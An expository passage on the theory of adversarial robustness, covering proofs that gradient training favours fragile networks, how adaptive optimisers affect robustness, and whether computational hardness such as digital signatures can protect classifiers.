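Training can favour a fragile network even when the training data use every direction. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives a small example with n training points, each on its own axis at distance √n from the origin. Half are labelled +1 and half −1. Two networks, each with one hidden ReLU unit per training point, output exactly the right label on every point.

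- In the robust network, each unit has a negative bias, which keeps it silent unless the input is well along its own axis. No change smaller than √n/2 can flip the answer at a training point.
- In the fragile network, the units have no bias and smaller weights. At any training point, every other unit is just on the verge of responding. A small push towards all the points of the opposite class switches on half of the units at once, and a change of length 2.83 turns an output of +1 into −1.

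At n = 3,072, the robust network withstands any change below 27.7, about ten times what the fragile network withstands. But ordinary training favours the fragile network. With the usual loss functions, gradient descent that runs long enough moves towards networks that achieve a given output on the training points with the smallest possible weights, counting biases as weights. The robust network's biases make its weights larger by this measure.

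Vardi and colleagues prove that training can fail to find a robust network with one hidden layer when the training points have length √n and are nearly at right angles to one another. For such points, a network exists that withstands perturbations of order √n. But training with extremely small steps until the loss approaches zero always produces a network that a single small perturbation, of order √(n/m), can fool at all m training points. This perturbation depends only on the training data, so it fools every network that training could produce, whatever the network's width or starting weights.

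The theorem applies only to small training sets, typically fewer than ten points when the points are random and have 3,072 dimensions. The experiments used up to n^1.5 random points, and the same perturbation direction still worked at lengths well below √n. But those points had random labels, so the networks could only memorise them, and Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond normal practice. Both the theorem and the experiments concern robustness only at training points.

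The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can also matter. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) analyses a linear classifier on data where one feature gives the label and each training example also has a few features that no other example shares. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, put equally large weights on all of these features. With 100 examples of each class, an ℓ∞ change of 0.005 is then enough to cause a misclassification, while plain gradient descent finds a classifier that withstands about 0.25. The best classifier, which uses only the feature that gives the label, withstands any change below 1. The adaptive solution also labels every new example as positive, so this is as much a failure of accuracy as of robustness. But Khoury reports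 that on MNIST and CIFAR-10, non-adaptive methods consistently gave more robust networks.

In Vardi and colleagues' setting, a robust network exists with the same architecture as the fragile networks that training produces. Someone who saw only the trained networks could vary the width and the starting weights a hundred times, find every network fragile, and wrongly conclude that the data make robustness impossible. The record of broken defences for images could be misread in the same way. Defences would keep failing in every situation in the table of possibilities, so their failure is evidence about the methods people have tried. It is evidence that the data make robustness impossible only to the extent that the other explanations can be ruled out. Khoury thinks that practical problems most likely have an efficient method that nobody has found yet.

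### Can hardness protect the defender?

Limits on computation also apply to attackers. A classifier with errors near almost every input would be safe in practice if finding those errors took too much computation for any attacker. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) show in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that this is possible for at least some tasks.

One construction starts from a task with a vulnerable classifier and attaches a digital signature to every input. A signature is a short code that only the holder of a private key can produce, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the signature is valid, the new classifier gives the original classifier's answer, and otherwise it rejects the input. An attacker who alters the input now needs a valid signature for the altered version, and no efficient method can forge one. An attacker with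 unlimited time could still find one by trying every possible signature. Adversarial examples therefore still exist, since signatures are short and replacing one is a small change to the input.

In the full construction, each input comes with its own public key, so the learner needs only ordinary samples. The attacker could try to replace the public key with one whose private key they know. An error-correcting code prevents this by spreading the key over so many bits that replacing it would exceed the attacker's budget. Garg and colleagues also construct a task with two labels where the classifier never rejects an input. The classifier's robust error is almost zero against efficient attackers and about one half against unlimited ones.

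They also prove that such a gap is impossible without hard computational problems. But in some settings hardness can't help the defender at all. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved that an efficient attack can find adversarial examples by changing only a vanishing fraction of the input's coordinates, if the coordinates are independent and the budget counts how many are changed. This result doesn't cover signed inputs, because the signature depends on the rest of the input.

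Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness could protect an image classifier. Existing networks lack this protection, since an attacker can follow their gradients to an error within a few dozen steps. The published defences that only made attacks harder to run came with no proof that finding an error was computationally hard. Signatures would solve only part of the problem. If a camera signed its photographs, nobody could alter them afterwards undetected, but a photograph of a stop sign with misleading stickers on it would still carry a valid signature.
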